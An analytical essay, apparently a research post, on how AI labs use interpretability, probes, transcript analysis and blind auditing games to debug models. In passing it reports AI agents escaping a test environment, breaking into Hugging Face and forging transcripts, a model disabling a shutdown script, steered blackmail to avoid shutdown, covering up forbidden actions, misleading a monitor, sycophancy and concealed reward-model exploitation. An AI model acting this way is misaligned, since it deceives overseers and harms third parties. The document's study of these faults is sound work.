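In under a year, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine five models before release: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Nanda, Engels and colleagues praise the Opus 4.5 audit in their post on pragmatic interpretability. Five models is enough to call the use of these tools standard practice, at least in pre-release testing. It is less clear whether engineers also use them routinely during training. The best public evidence on that is what the laboratories say about their interpretability teams and whom they bring in to help.

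### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that the focus of Anthropic's interpretability team had changed over the previous year. The team used to work mainly towards a full explanation of neural networks, by breaking a model into understandable components and describing how they interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey writes that it now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

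Part of the reason is technical, since a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The other reasons concern how recent models behave. Claude models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so somebody has to investigate and explain the causes to the public. These investigations often have to establish what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its context drove the decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team has worked on the cybersecurity incidents and on a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models.

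Lindsey's concern that models will write down less of their thinking also applies to models other than Claude. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

All this is good evidence that Anthropic wants help with debugging, although it comes from the team that supplies the help. It is weaker evidence that the help already works. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are meant to catch some of what the black-box monitors miss.

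Compute probably limits them too, because full readouts take too much of it to produce for every token of every conversation. A monitor with wide coverage would have to sample a few tokens or use a method that needs less compute.

A production monitor runs all the time, so its use is routine, but root-cause analysis, the team's other main line of safety work, is much closer to debugging. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, lists the methods as changing the context, resampling the model's response, analysing activations and locating the components involved. The first two are black-box methods, which is consistent with how Anthropic investigated the cybersecurity incidents.

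According to Sina, the team has also made early progress in using AI research agents to locate components linked to alignment problems. Such agents could make the tools much more routine, because a person may need days to work through a large attribution graph and few engineers have days to spend on a minor fault. An engineer who knows which features drive a behaviour can suppress them, but still has to find out which training data or grader strengthened them. Anthropic looked for that kind of cause after the cybersecurity incidents and did not find a single one.

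### What daily work with features looks like

In a research note in the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner write that auditing a model often involves picking out, from many similar-looking features, the one that causes a worrying behaviour. Their wording suggests that this task comes up regularly. Most of the note is about how poorly the usual feature descriptions help with it.

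In the researchers' example, two features that track green are active on the same token of the prompt "What is the color of grass?" They look almost the same in a feature browser, because the same kinds of passages activate them and both make green-related output tokens more likely. But when the researchers inhibited one of them, the model still answered "Green", and when they inhibited the other, it answered "Red". The first feature turned out to deal with green as a colour code in programming. When the model was asked for the hexadecimal value of green, inhibiting that feature changed its answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

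To tell such features apart, the researchers looked at which later features each one influences. They weighted the connections by how often the two features are active together, so that the ranking reflects what happens on real text. They then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features, only one of which changed the model's answer when inhibited, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. The score for a group was:

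normalised rank = (rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

Ranking the right feature second out of five gives a score of (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25. A perfect ranker scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5.

With only the passages that most strongly activate each feature, Opus 4.7 scored 0.457. Adding the output tokens that each feature promotes changed the score to 0.446, and adding the later features as well improved it to 0.355. On these groups, Opus 4.7 did barely better than guessing with the information in a standard feature browser, and it was still far from dependable with the later features included. The researchers chose groups of features that look alike, so the scores exaggerate the problem for features in general. But auditors have to deal with lookalikes, and anyone who assumes that a feature's label in a browser identifies the cause of a fault will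 sometimes be wrong.

The researchers also tried the method on a real audit question, using several features related to desperation and a scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of the features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were linked to talking about it. Steering towards that feature made the model blackmail, while steering towards the others had no effect. The researchers say this can help them focus their monitoring better, but they don't mention removing the behaviour.

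### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, on 1 December 2025, and argued for it at greater length. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want each project to start from a real goal and then set a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that measures progress toward that goal. If the goal is to stop models from noticing when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to lower the rate at which a current model notices.

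They came to this view partly through their own work with SAEs. They had worked for months to improve how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, but in hindsight they could not say what a better score was good for. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much error would be tolerable for debugging. They learned more when they switched to practical tasks, and some of the results were discouraging enough that they gave SAE research a lower priority. They still considered SAEs useful, but not enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

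The second part of the argument is to try easy methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down soon, while it was still solving maths problems. White-box methods take substantial resources on such a large model, so its developer's interpretability team began by reading its written reasoning, which appeared to show a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team ended the investigation without using any interpretability tools.

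The team's everyday habits are consistent with this. It gives a new research direction about two weeks to show promise. In a talk, Nanda described going through transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks for a score, and finding "a lot of weird stuff in there". This is close to debugging a training run, and it was done by examining text.

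Much of the difference between Anthropic's elaborate tools and Google DeepMind's simpler ones may come from what each company has already built, not just from preference, because the first attribution graph of a new model takes far more work than the hundredth. Nanda, Engels and colleagues point out that how easy a tool is to use depends on this earlier work. If a laboratory has trained transcoders and can produce an attribution graph with little effort, they think the graph should be a standard tool. They also report that Lindsey's team at Anthropic experiments with features, probes and steering until it understands what is going on, and uses objective tests mainly as a final check. They consider that team unusually successful and think most others would need more discipline.

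Some readers of the post disliked the whole approach. One objected that asking every project for a plausible route to impact drives people away from important discoveries, because nobody could have identified such a route for Newton's or Darwin's work in advance. The team concedes that basic science may produce the largest breakthroughs and that its own members disagree about how much of it to do, but replies that researchers enjoy basic science and will do plenty of it anyway. For debugging, the pragmatic side seems to have the better argument, since an engineer with a broken model needs a tool that works soon. The next useful tool may still come from research that had no clear route to impact when it began.

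### The probes in Gemini

The team distinguishes its research from applied interpretability, which it defines as work whose objective is a present-day task, such as monitoring for misuse. Google DeepMind also does applied interpretability. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues, describes probes that detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. This research informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini.

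The hardest problem was that probes which did well on short inputs did worse on long ones. A probe scores each token, and the developer must choose how to combine the scores into one verdict. If 20 tokens of a 10,000-token conversation score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01, which looks harmless, but the maximum is still 5. The researchers tried designs in which the highest-scoring tokens decide the result. These worked better on long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and conversations with many turns.

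The best results for the money came from combining a probe with a language model that had instructions to judge the conversation. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attempted attack, and a probe catches 90% of the attacks but also flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations there are 100 attacks. The probe flags 90 of them, along with 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Nobody could block users on that basis, but the developer can send the flagged conversations to the more careful judge. The average cost per conversation is then:

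average cost = p + r × c

Here p is the compute the probe uses per conversation, c is the compute the language model uses per conversation, and r is the share of conversations that the probe passes on. If the probe uses a thousandth as much compute as the language model and passes on 1% of conversations, the average is 0.011c per conversation, about a ninetieth of what the language model would use to process every conversation. The language model cannot catch the ten attacks that the probe missed, because it never receives them.

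This is the clearest case of an interpretability method in routine use at Google, but it isn't used for debugging. The probes monitor what people ask Gemini to do, so an alarm means that a user may be attempting misuse, though Gemini may be working perfectly. The method also requires very little interpretation, because the classifier can distinguish cyberattacks from other requests without anyone understanding how the model represents a cyberattack.

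### OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire

OpenAI has said more plainly than any other large laboratory that it wants interpretability for debugging, and it said so about the work of outside researchers. On 16 November 2026, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations would work within it. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce evaluate AI models, and Goodfire is an interpretability startup.

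In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes at length the terms of Goodfire's work with OpenAI. According to the quoted passages, Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who are meant to use them to make safety improvements, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses.

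Depending on the assessment, the outside teams can get checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and technical documents, and can talk with the researchers and engineers responsible. This is close to ideal access for debugging. Anthropic could trace the Russian replies to their source because the same people could read the activations and then search the training data. A startup that has only the finished model can read the activations but can't search the training data.

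Mowshowitz says the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. His reaction is easy to understand given the other three assessors' terms.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms that set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Analysing model internals to monitor training runs, debug and improve alignment | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; publishes findings as it goes |
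| Apollo Research | Checking whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | Reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks without payment; editorial control of its report |

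Apollo Research, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI, and most of their terms cover what happens if their findings are unwelcome. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

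Transluce has accepted tighter limits in its pilot with OpenAI. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish anything about such models, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors.

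Goodfire's stated task does not include such a verdict. Like consultants, its researchers will succeed if OpenAI's researchers find the results useful, so Mowshowitz's remark is fair in that respect. His remark doesn't settle whether the work is paid, because the description he quotes does not mention payment. An ordinary contractor would also be unlikely to publish its findings, so how much Goodfire publishes will be better evidence of the nature of the arrangement than the word "assessor".

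Critics said that all four agreements fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

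These limits would hamper a debugger at least as much as an auditor. When Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing down wrong answers to maths problems, it was people who knew the training data who suspected it. Somebody who finds a strange feature in a checkpoint needs to be able to ask the person who prepared last month's dataset whether they recognise it. If Goodfire's researchers have to arrange that conversation through a liaison, they will be slower than OpenAI's own staff with the same tools.

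### In-house capacity at OpenAI

The agreement suggests that OpenAI may lack the people to do this work itself, and there is some evidence for this. Altman and Goodfire held talks, which included a possible acquisition, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. OpenAI also appears to have lost Dan Mossing, who helped develop its latent-attribution method in 2025 and is listed as an Anthropic author on the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues about natural-language readouts.

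There is also no sign that anyone examined the models' internals after the worst of the breaches. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what had happened. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

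The blogger James Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He says the same of OpenAI's own 51-page report in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). The written evidence had an obvious weakness because the agents had researched how to edit their transcripts, and METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

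The absence of a word from a report is weak evidence about what engineers did. OpenAI told METR that the main model, an internal research system, was not available even to its own researchers, which is a better reason to think that nobody examined the model's activations afterwards. Without access, even a skilled interpretability team could not have examined them. OpenAI's lesson from the breach concerned monitoring written reasoning rather than examining activations. It says the monitor it uses now would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though Henry points out that the monitor was not running at the time.

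OpenAI's own studies of persona features and latent attribution are also evidence that it can do the work. It may have too few people who can do it for the number of models it trains, or it may have decided that buying a ready-made platform is quicker than maintaining its own. It may also want a partner whose findings outsiders will take more seriously than its own. The announcement fits any of these explanations. If OpenAI is short of people, debugging with interpretability was probably rare there before November 2026, but if it mainly wanted a better platform, its staff may have been doing such work for years.

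The agreement also provides no evidence yet about results. It shows that OpenAI thinks debugging a training run by looking inside the model is worth trying, even with an outside team that has access to some of its most sensitive material. No laboratory had publicly said that much before any fault had been fixed. Evidence that the practice is routine would have to come later, for instance if OpenAI kept Goodfire's researchers on for the next large run, or if its engineers began to use the platform without them.

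### Other developers

These accounts cover three companies and don't describe how Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers debug their models. Those developers may use interpretability too, since any developer can read the activations of its own models, and a probe or a steering direction takes few resources to make. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are visible largely because their interpretability teams publish a lot.

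Chinese developers are a confusing case because outsiders study their models so often. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, the small model in the test of misleading readouts, comes from Alibaba. Such research shows what the tools can do on a Chinese model, but not whether the engineers who trained the model used them.

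## Failures found and fixed without interpretability

The successes of interpretability tools are hard to judge without knowing how developers find faults when they don't use them. Several companies have published detailed accounts of failures that reached their customers. None of the accounts below mentions an SAE, an attribution graph, a probe or any other tool for interpreting activations. Engineers found the causes by comparing versions, searching data, rereading code and listening to complaints. They may also have tried interpretability tools, since a report written for customers may leave out failed attempts.

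### Faults outside the network

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the software that serves the model. The bugs overlapped in time and produced a confusing mix of symptoms.

One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers raised that to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Another bug, a misconfiguration on one type of chip, gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question might have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle.

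The remaining bug was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip. The serving software picks each token from the most probable candidates, and the bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is dropped, the second is picked two times out of three. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

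Anthropic investigated after users reported problems. Engineers wrote a small program that reproduced the compiler bug on the affected chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They corrected the routing and rolled back the changes that had led to the compiler bug and the stray characters. The company's evaluations had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

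Interpretability could have done little here because the model's weights were fine, though it might have helped to rule out the model as the cause. Opus 4.6's Russian replies left early traces in its activations, so a Thai word that appears without such traces probably comes from a fault in the serving software. But running the same prompt on different hardware is an easier test, and recording activations might have made the compiler bug disappear, as other debugging tools did.

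OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its coding agent, which sometimes switched languages in the middle of a sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week solely on proposing and testing explanations for users' complaints. They linked complaints to the exact hardware involved, ran evaluations on each type of hardware, and re-reviewed more than 100 code changes. They also trained statistical models to relate users' return rates to software version, hardware and other factors. They found no single large cause of the complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. The language switching came from a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format.

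Wrong-language text has had at least three causes at two companies: mistranslated training examples, a misconfigured server and a sampling bug. An engineer who started with the activations would have looked in the wrong place in two of the three cases.

Failures can also come from the prompt. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 partly to a new instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. Engineers found this cause through ablations, removing lines from the prompt and rerunning a broad set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they immediately reverted the change. xAI used the same method in July 2025 after its chatbot Grok posted offensive material. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code change had restored a set of deprecated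 instructions, and xAI ran ablations to find the lines responsible. Removing a line from a prompt tests a cause as directly as steering does, and requires no access to the weights.

Another cause of the Claude Code complaints was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm it. Afterwards they gave the faulty code to Anthropic's automated code reviewer, which found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. As models get better at reviewing code, black-box debugging of ordinary software will probably get faster.

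### Faults in the rewards

Interpretability is more likely to help when training itself has gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in the standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway.

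The company completed the rollout on a Friday and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 0.86 to 0.66, but with equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

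Confirming the cause would have required retraining the model with individual changes removed, which OpenAI does not report doing. It could fix the problem without knowing the cause by returning to the old model, which it still had.

Comparing SAE features before and after the update, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, might have shown features for flattery growing. This would have been useful because nobody had planned to measure sycophancy before the launch. But testers had already warned OpenAI, which set the warning aside because users seemed to like the model. It might well have set aside a ranking of features too. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and allowing concerns about behaviour to block a launch.

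Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained in November 2025 about the model's overfamiliar tone, and staff began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin" in the check. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1.

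The problem got worse with GPT-5.4, and staff found that the word "goblin" was concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with it as without it.

OpenAI then used Codex to compare training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with those words. That didn't explain why goblins also appeared for users with other settings, so staff tracked the word during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. Its use rose by nearly the same proportion in both, and they concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Reusing the model's outputs as training examples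 may have reinforced it. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. Anthropic's accounts of looking inside its models report no such repair. OpenAI's repair was incomplete, though. Training of GPT-5.5 had started before OpenAI found the cause, so that model also tended to mention goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. The published figures do not cover a model trained after the repair.

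Black-box methods worked well here because researchers knew which word to count. Counting it across a week of ChatGPT traffic takes very little computing, and a feature for goblins could hardly have improved on the count. Interpretability might have helped explain why the habit spread. Researchers could have looked for persona features, like those OpenAI had found in GPT-4o, and checked whether the same ones were active with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had also published its latent-attribution method by then. It mentions neither approach in its account of the goblins, which ends by referring to new tools for auditing models without describing them.

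### Two debugging loops in one training run

OpenAI needed months to connect the goblins to a reward. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from SII and Xinxu AI, describes a more systematic way to search for causes while a model is still in training. The team trained the language model 801-30B-A3B from scratch on 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. It had resources for only one full run, so it could not test a suspected cause by starting again. Before the full run, it trained two pilot models, stopping them at 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. AI agents did much of the investigation, using a shared record of training metrics, code changes, settings, data and test results.

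The team used two debugging procedures, which it calls loops. In the infrastructure loop, the team starts from an unusual training metric and looks for the code or setting that caused it. In the data loop, the team starts from an odd output and looks for the training data behind it.

The main example of the infrastructure loop involves the model's design, known as a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router overuses some experts, the others learn little, so developers add a penalty for uneven loads. Too strong a penalty also does harm, because it stops the experts from specialising. A common measure of the imbalance is:

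MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − average load) / average load

If the average expert receives 100 tokens and the busiest receives 250, MaxVio is 1.5. A value of 0 means every expert receives the same number of tokens.

In the first pilot, MaxVio fell to low levels across the layers, which suggested that the penalty was too strong. In the second, the overall figure looked normal, but layers 15 and 18 had large, persistent imbalances. The model copies the design of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them, so an average expert receives one token in 16. MaxVio reaches its maximum of 15 when one expert receives every token. In layer 15 it passed 14, which by the usual formula means that a single expert was handling at least about 94% of the tokens.

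To find the cause, the agents searched more than 130 versions of the code and 106 settings. They narrowed it down to a change in how the code applied the penalty, which interacted with how the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) handled certain groups of weights. The team cut the strength of the penalty from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴, reduced the learning rate, and gave the router a different optimiser. For the main run, the team also calculated the penalty over a whole batch of text instead of over each small part, and changed which weights the optimiser pulls towards zero.

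At 3 trillion tokens, layer 15 had a MaxVio of around 5 in the main run, so its busiest expert handled about 38% of the tokens. The imbalance later grew and stayed high, so the team had reduced the fault but not removed it. The team had also changed several things at once, and the comparison can't show which change helped.

The report suggests that MaxVio may give early warning of trouble, because the model's test scores flattened at about the time layer 15 reached its plateau. Another result in the report makes this less convincing. The team gave checkpoints from between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens a short round of training on worked examples. Scores after this training rose from 65.34 to 66.83 across these checkpoints, even though their original scores had stayed near 61, so the model was apparently still improving in ways the original tests did not detect.

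MaxVio is a count of tokens taken inside the model. It shows that an expert is overloaded, but not what the expert has learned or how it affects an answer, so measuring it is not interpretability. The same applies to the other internal metrics the team tracked, such as the loss at each layer and the size of the updates to each part of the network. Interpretability would mean studying which tokens the overloaded expert receives and what it does with them. The team only needed to find the code responsible, and a count was enough for that. Evidence that a developer tracks internal metrics is therefore not evidence that it uses features or probes.

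The data loop is closer to what Anthropic did with the Russian replies. Agents collected strange responses from the pilot models, grouped them by pattern, wrote a detector for each pattern and ran the detectors over all 1,053 parts of the training data. People decided which matches to pursue first. The agents then traced the bad text back through more than 30 processing stages and proposed repairs, which people approved or sent back. The table gives the report's three main examples.

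| Prompt | Pilot model's output | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "deepseek" | Text resembling a secret access key, then the same block of settings repeated | Poorly cleaned configuration files in the code data | Remove such text during processing |
| A request for a dinner recommendation | An invented multiple-choice question about whether a sentence makes sense | Large numbers of these questions in a public dataset | Filter synthetic data more strictly |
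| A marker announcing a new example | Endless, nearly identical division problems | Too little variety in the prompts used to generate synthetic data | Vary the prompts |

The team re-evaluated the model after these repairs but does not report how often each pattern occurred before and after. It also traced advertisements in the model's output to low-quality web pages, and found a bug that changed the order of the training data when a run resumed on a different hardware setup. In total, it resolved five problems that involved more than one team in about a month, and says that such diagnoses can otherwise take months. Average scores at 1 trillion tokens rose from 47.78 in the first pilot to 56.83 in the main run, but the increase also reflects better data and other changes to the training recipe.

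With the data loop, a developer can trace an odd reply to the responsible training examples without reading any activations. This works best when the fault leaves recognisable text behind. Faults in preference data are harder to find this way, because both responses can look normal when only the label is wrong.

### Reading transcripts at scale

Transcripts of agents' messages, tool calls and results are another kind of evidence. A single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so nobody can read many of them. Transluce's tool Docent uses language models to summarise, group and search these transcripts. Transluce says some users also apply it to transcripts from reinforcement learning, to look for unwanted behaviour during training.

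Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The investigators reran the benchmark and found a gap of 11.4 points. They then had a language model compare more than 100 failed runs with successful runs by the other model on the same task. They found a likely explanation in under an hour. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex, often during slow jobs such as training a model or installing large packages. The benchmark's instructions did not mention a time limit.

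On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points. This supports the time-limit explanation, but the comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, which may be the ones where the newer model is weaker. Rerunning all the tasks with a longer limit would be a better test. Examining activations would be an odd way to look for this fault, since the model may have been following a sensible plan under a limit it hadn't been told about.

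Docent's findings have since become easier to check. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a system in which database queries select the transcripts and a language model answers a set question about each one, citing specific passages. In a demonstration, Transluce used it to find cases of cheating on a software benchmark in about 15 minutes. Transluce built the system because coding agents that analyse transcripts can misread data or pick misleading examples, and these mistakes are not visible in the final answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a similar tool, and AISI's *Transect* (2026) also warns that language models can misjudge transcripts.

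Natural-language readouts of activations have the same weakness, but errors in a transcript summary are easier to catch because a person can open the cited passage and check whether the agent did what the summary describes. Transcript analysis also needs much less compute than a full readout, because a language model only has to read the transcript once.

Transcripts are also easier for outsiders to get. For its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce will have many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, along with the models' unedited reasoning. The published terms do not mention activations.

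The main limitation is that a transcript may omit the relevant evidence or contain a misleading version of it. For example, Claude Mythos 5's claims that it was attacking a simulation misled Anthropic's monitor.

### Where internal tools have an advantage

The best debugging method depends largely on where the fault is. When the cause is in the serving software, a prompt or a test environment, interpretability does little more than help rule out the model. Engineers can undo a change or remove a line and see whether the fault goes away. For faults in the training code, ordinary metrics are the natural place to start. When the model repeats a distinctive word or template, few methods work better than text search.

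Internal tools are more useful when the model's text conceals or omits something important. Searching the text for words could not have shown how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if it stopped recognising tests, or whether Opus 4.6 meant to deceive anyone when it ignored the calculator. Internal tools may also help when nobody knows what to look for. For example, a language model can grade replies for sycophancy, but only after somebody has thought of measuring it, and comparing features could prompt someone to do that.

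The published failures probably make black-box methods look better than they are. Companies publicly explain failures that customers have noticed, so these faults were visible in the models' output from the start. The cases from Anthropic's interpretability work have the opposite bias. A fairer comparison would give the same hidden fault to investigators with and without access to the model's internals.

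## Blind tests of whether the tools help an investigator

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by planting a fault in a model and asking people or AI agents who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often investigators reach it with and without access to the model's internals. They can also count the failures, which case reports tend to leave out.

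### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known test of this kind is in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One group of staff trained a fault into Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four teams who had not seen the training tried to find it.

The fault involved the reward model, a second AI trained to imitate human judgement, which scores responses during post-training. The group invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used made-up documents to teach Claude about all 52, then trained it to exploit 47. The model then exploited the other five too. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly scored them highly, so the group concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained the model never to admit that it had this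 aim.

The teams had varying access to the model and to a sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. All three successful teams found the small set of documents about reward-model errors. They could then read the list of errors in the documents or ask the model for it.

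In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using SAE features. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until it found one for reward-model errors. Anthropic then tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents both discuss unwanted AI behaviour, so the SAE result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the SAE had uncovered hidden information.

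SAE features did better when the investigator started from a bad output. A search based on a recipe for a chocolate omelette returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. Anthropic switched those features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This case is the better argument for SAEs because it is closer to ordinary debugging, in which an engineer has a bad output and no theory.

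Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real fault may not trace back to any small set of documents. Four teams are also too few to estimate how long the job would have taken without features. Most later tests count successes and don't measure investigators' time, although an engineering manager would probably most like to know how much time the tools save.

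### The same game with AI investigators

A person can play the auditing game only once, but researchers can restart an AI agent as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent tools for chat, data search and interpretability. It won 13% of the time. It tended to stick to an early theory, and when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search were both key to winning. The researchers had also used the game to develop the agent, which may have inflated the results. The agent sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't, so it is an imperfect guide to which tools would help people.

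According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the earlier agents could win when the SAE's training data included the made-up documents, but failed when it did not. In their own 2026 version of the game, they trained an SAE and a natural-language readout only on generic text. Anthropic reports that agents with the readout found the cause 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the faulty model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any setup.

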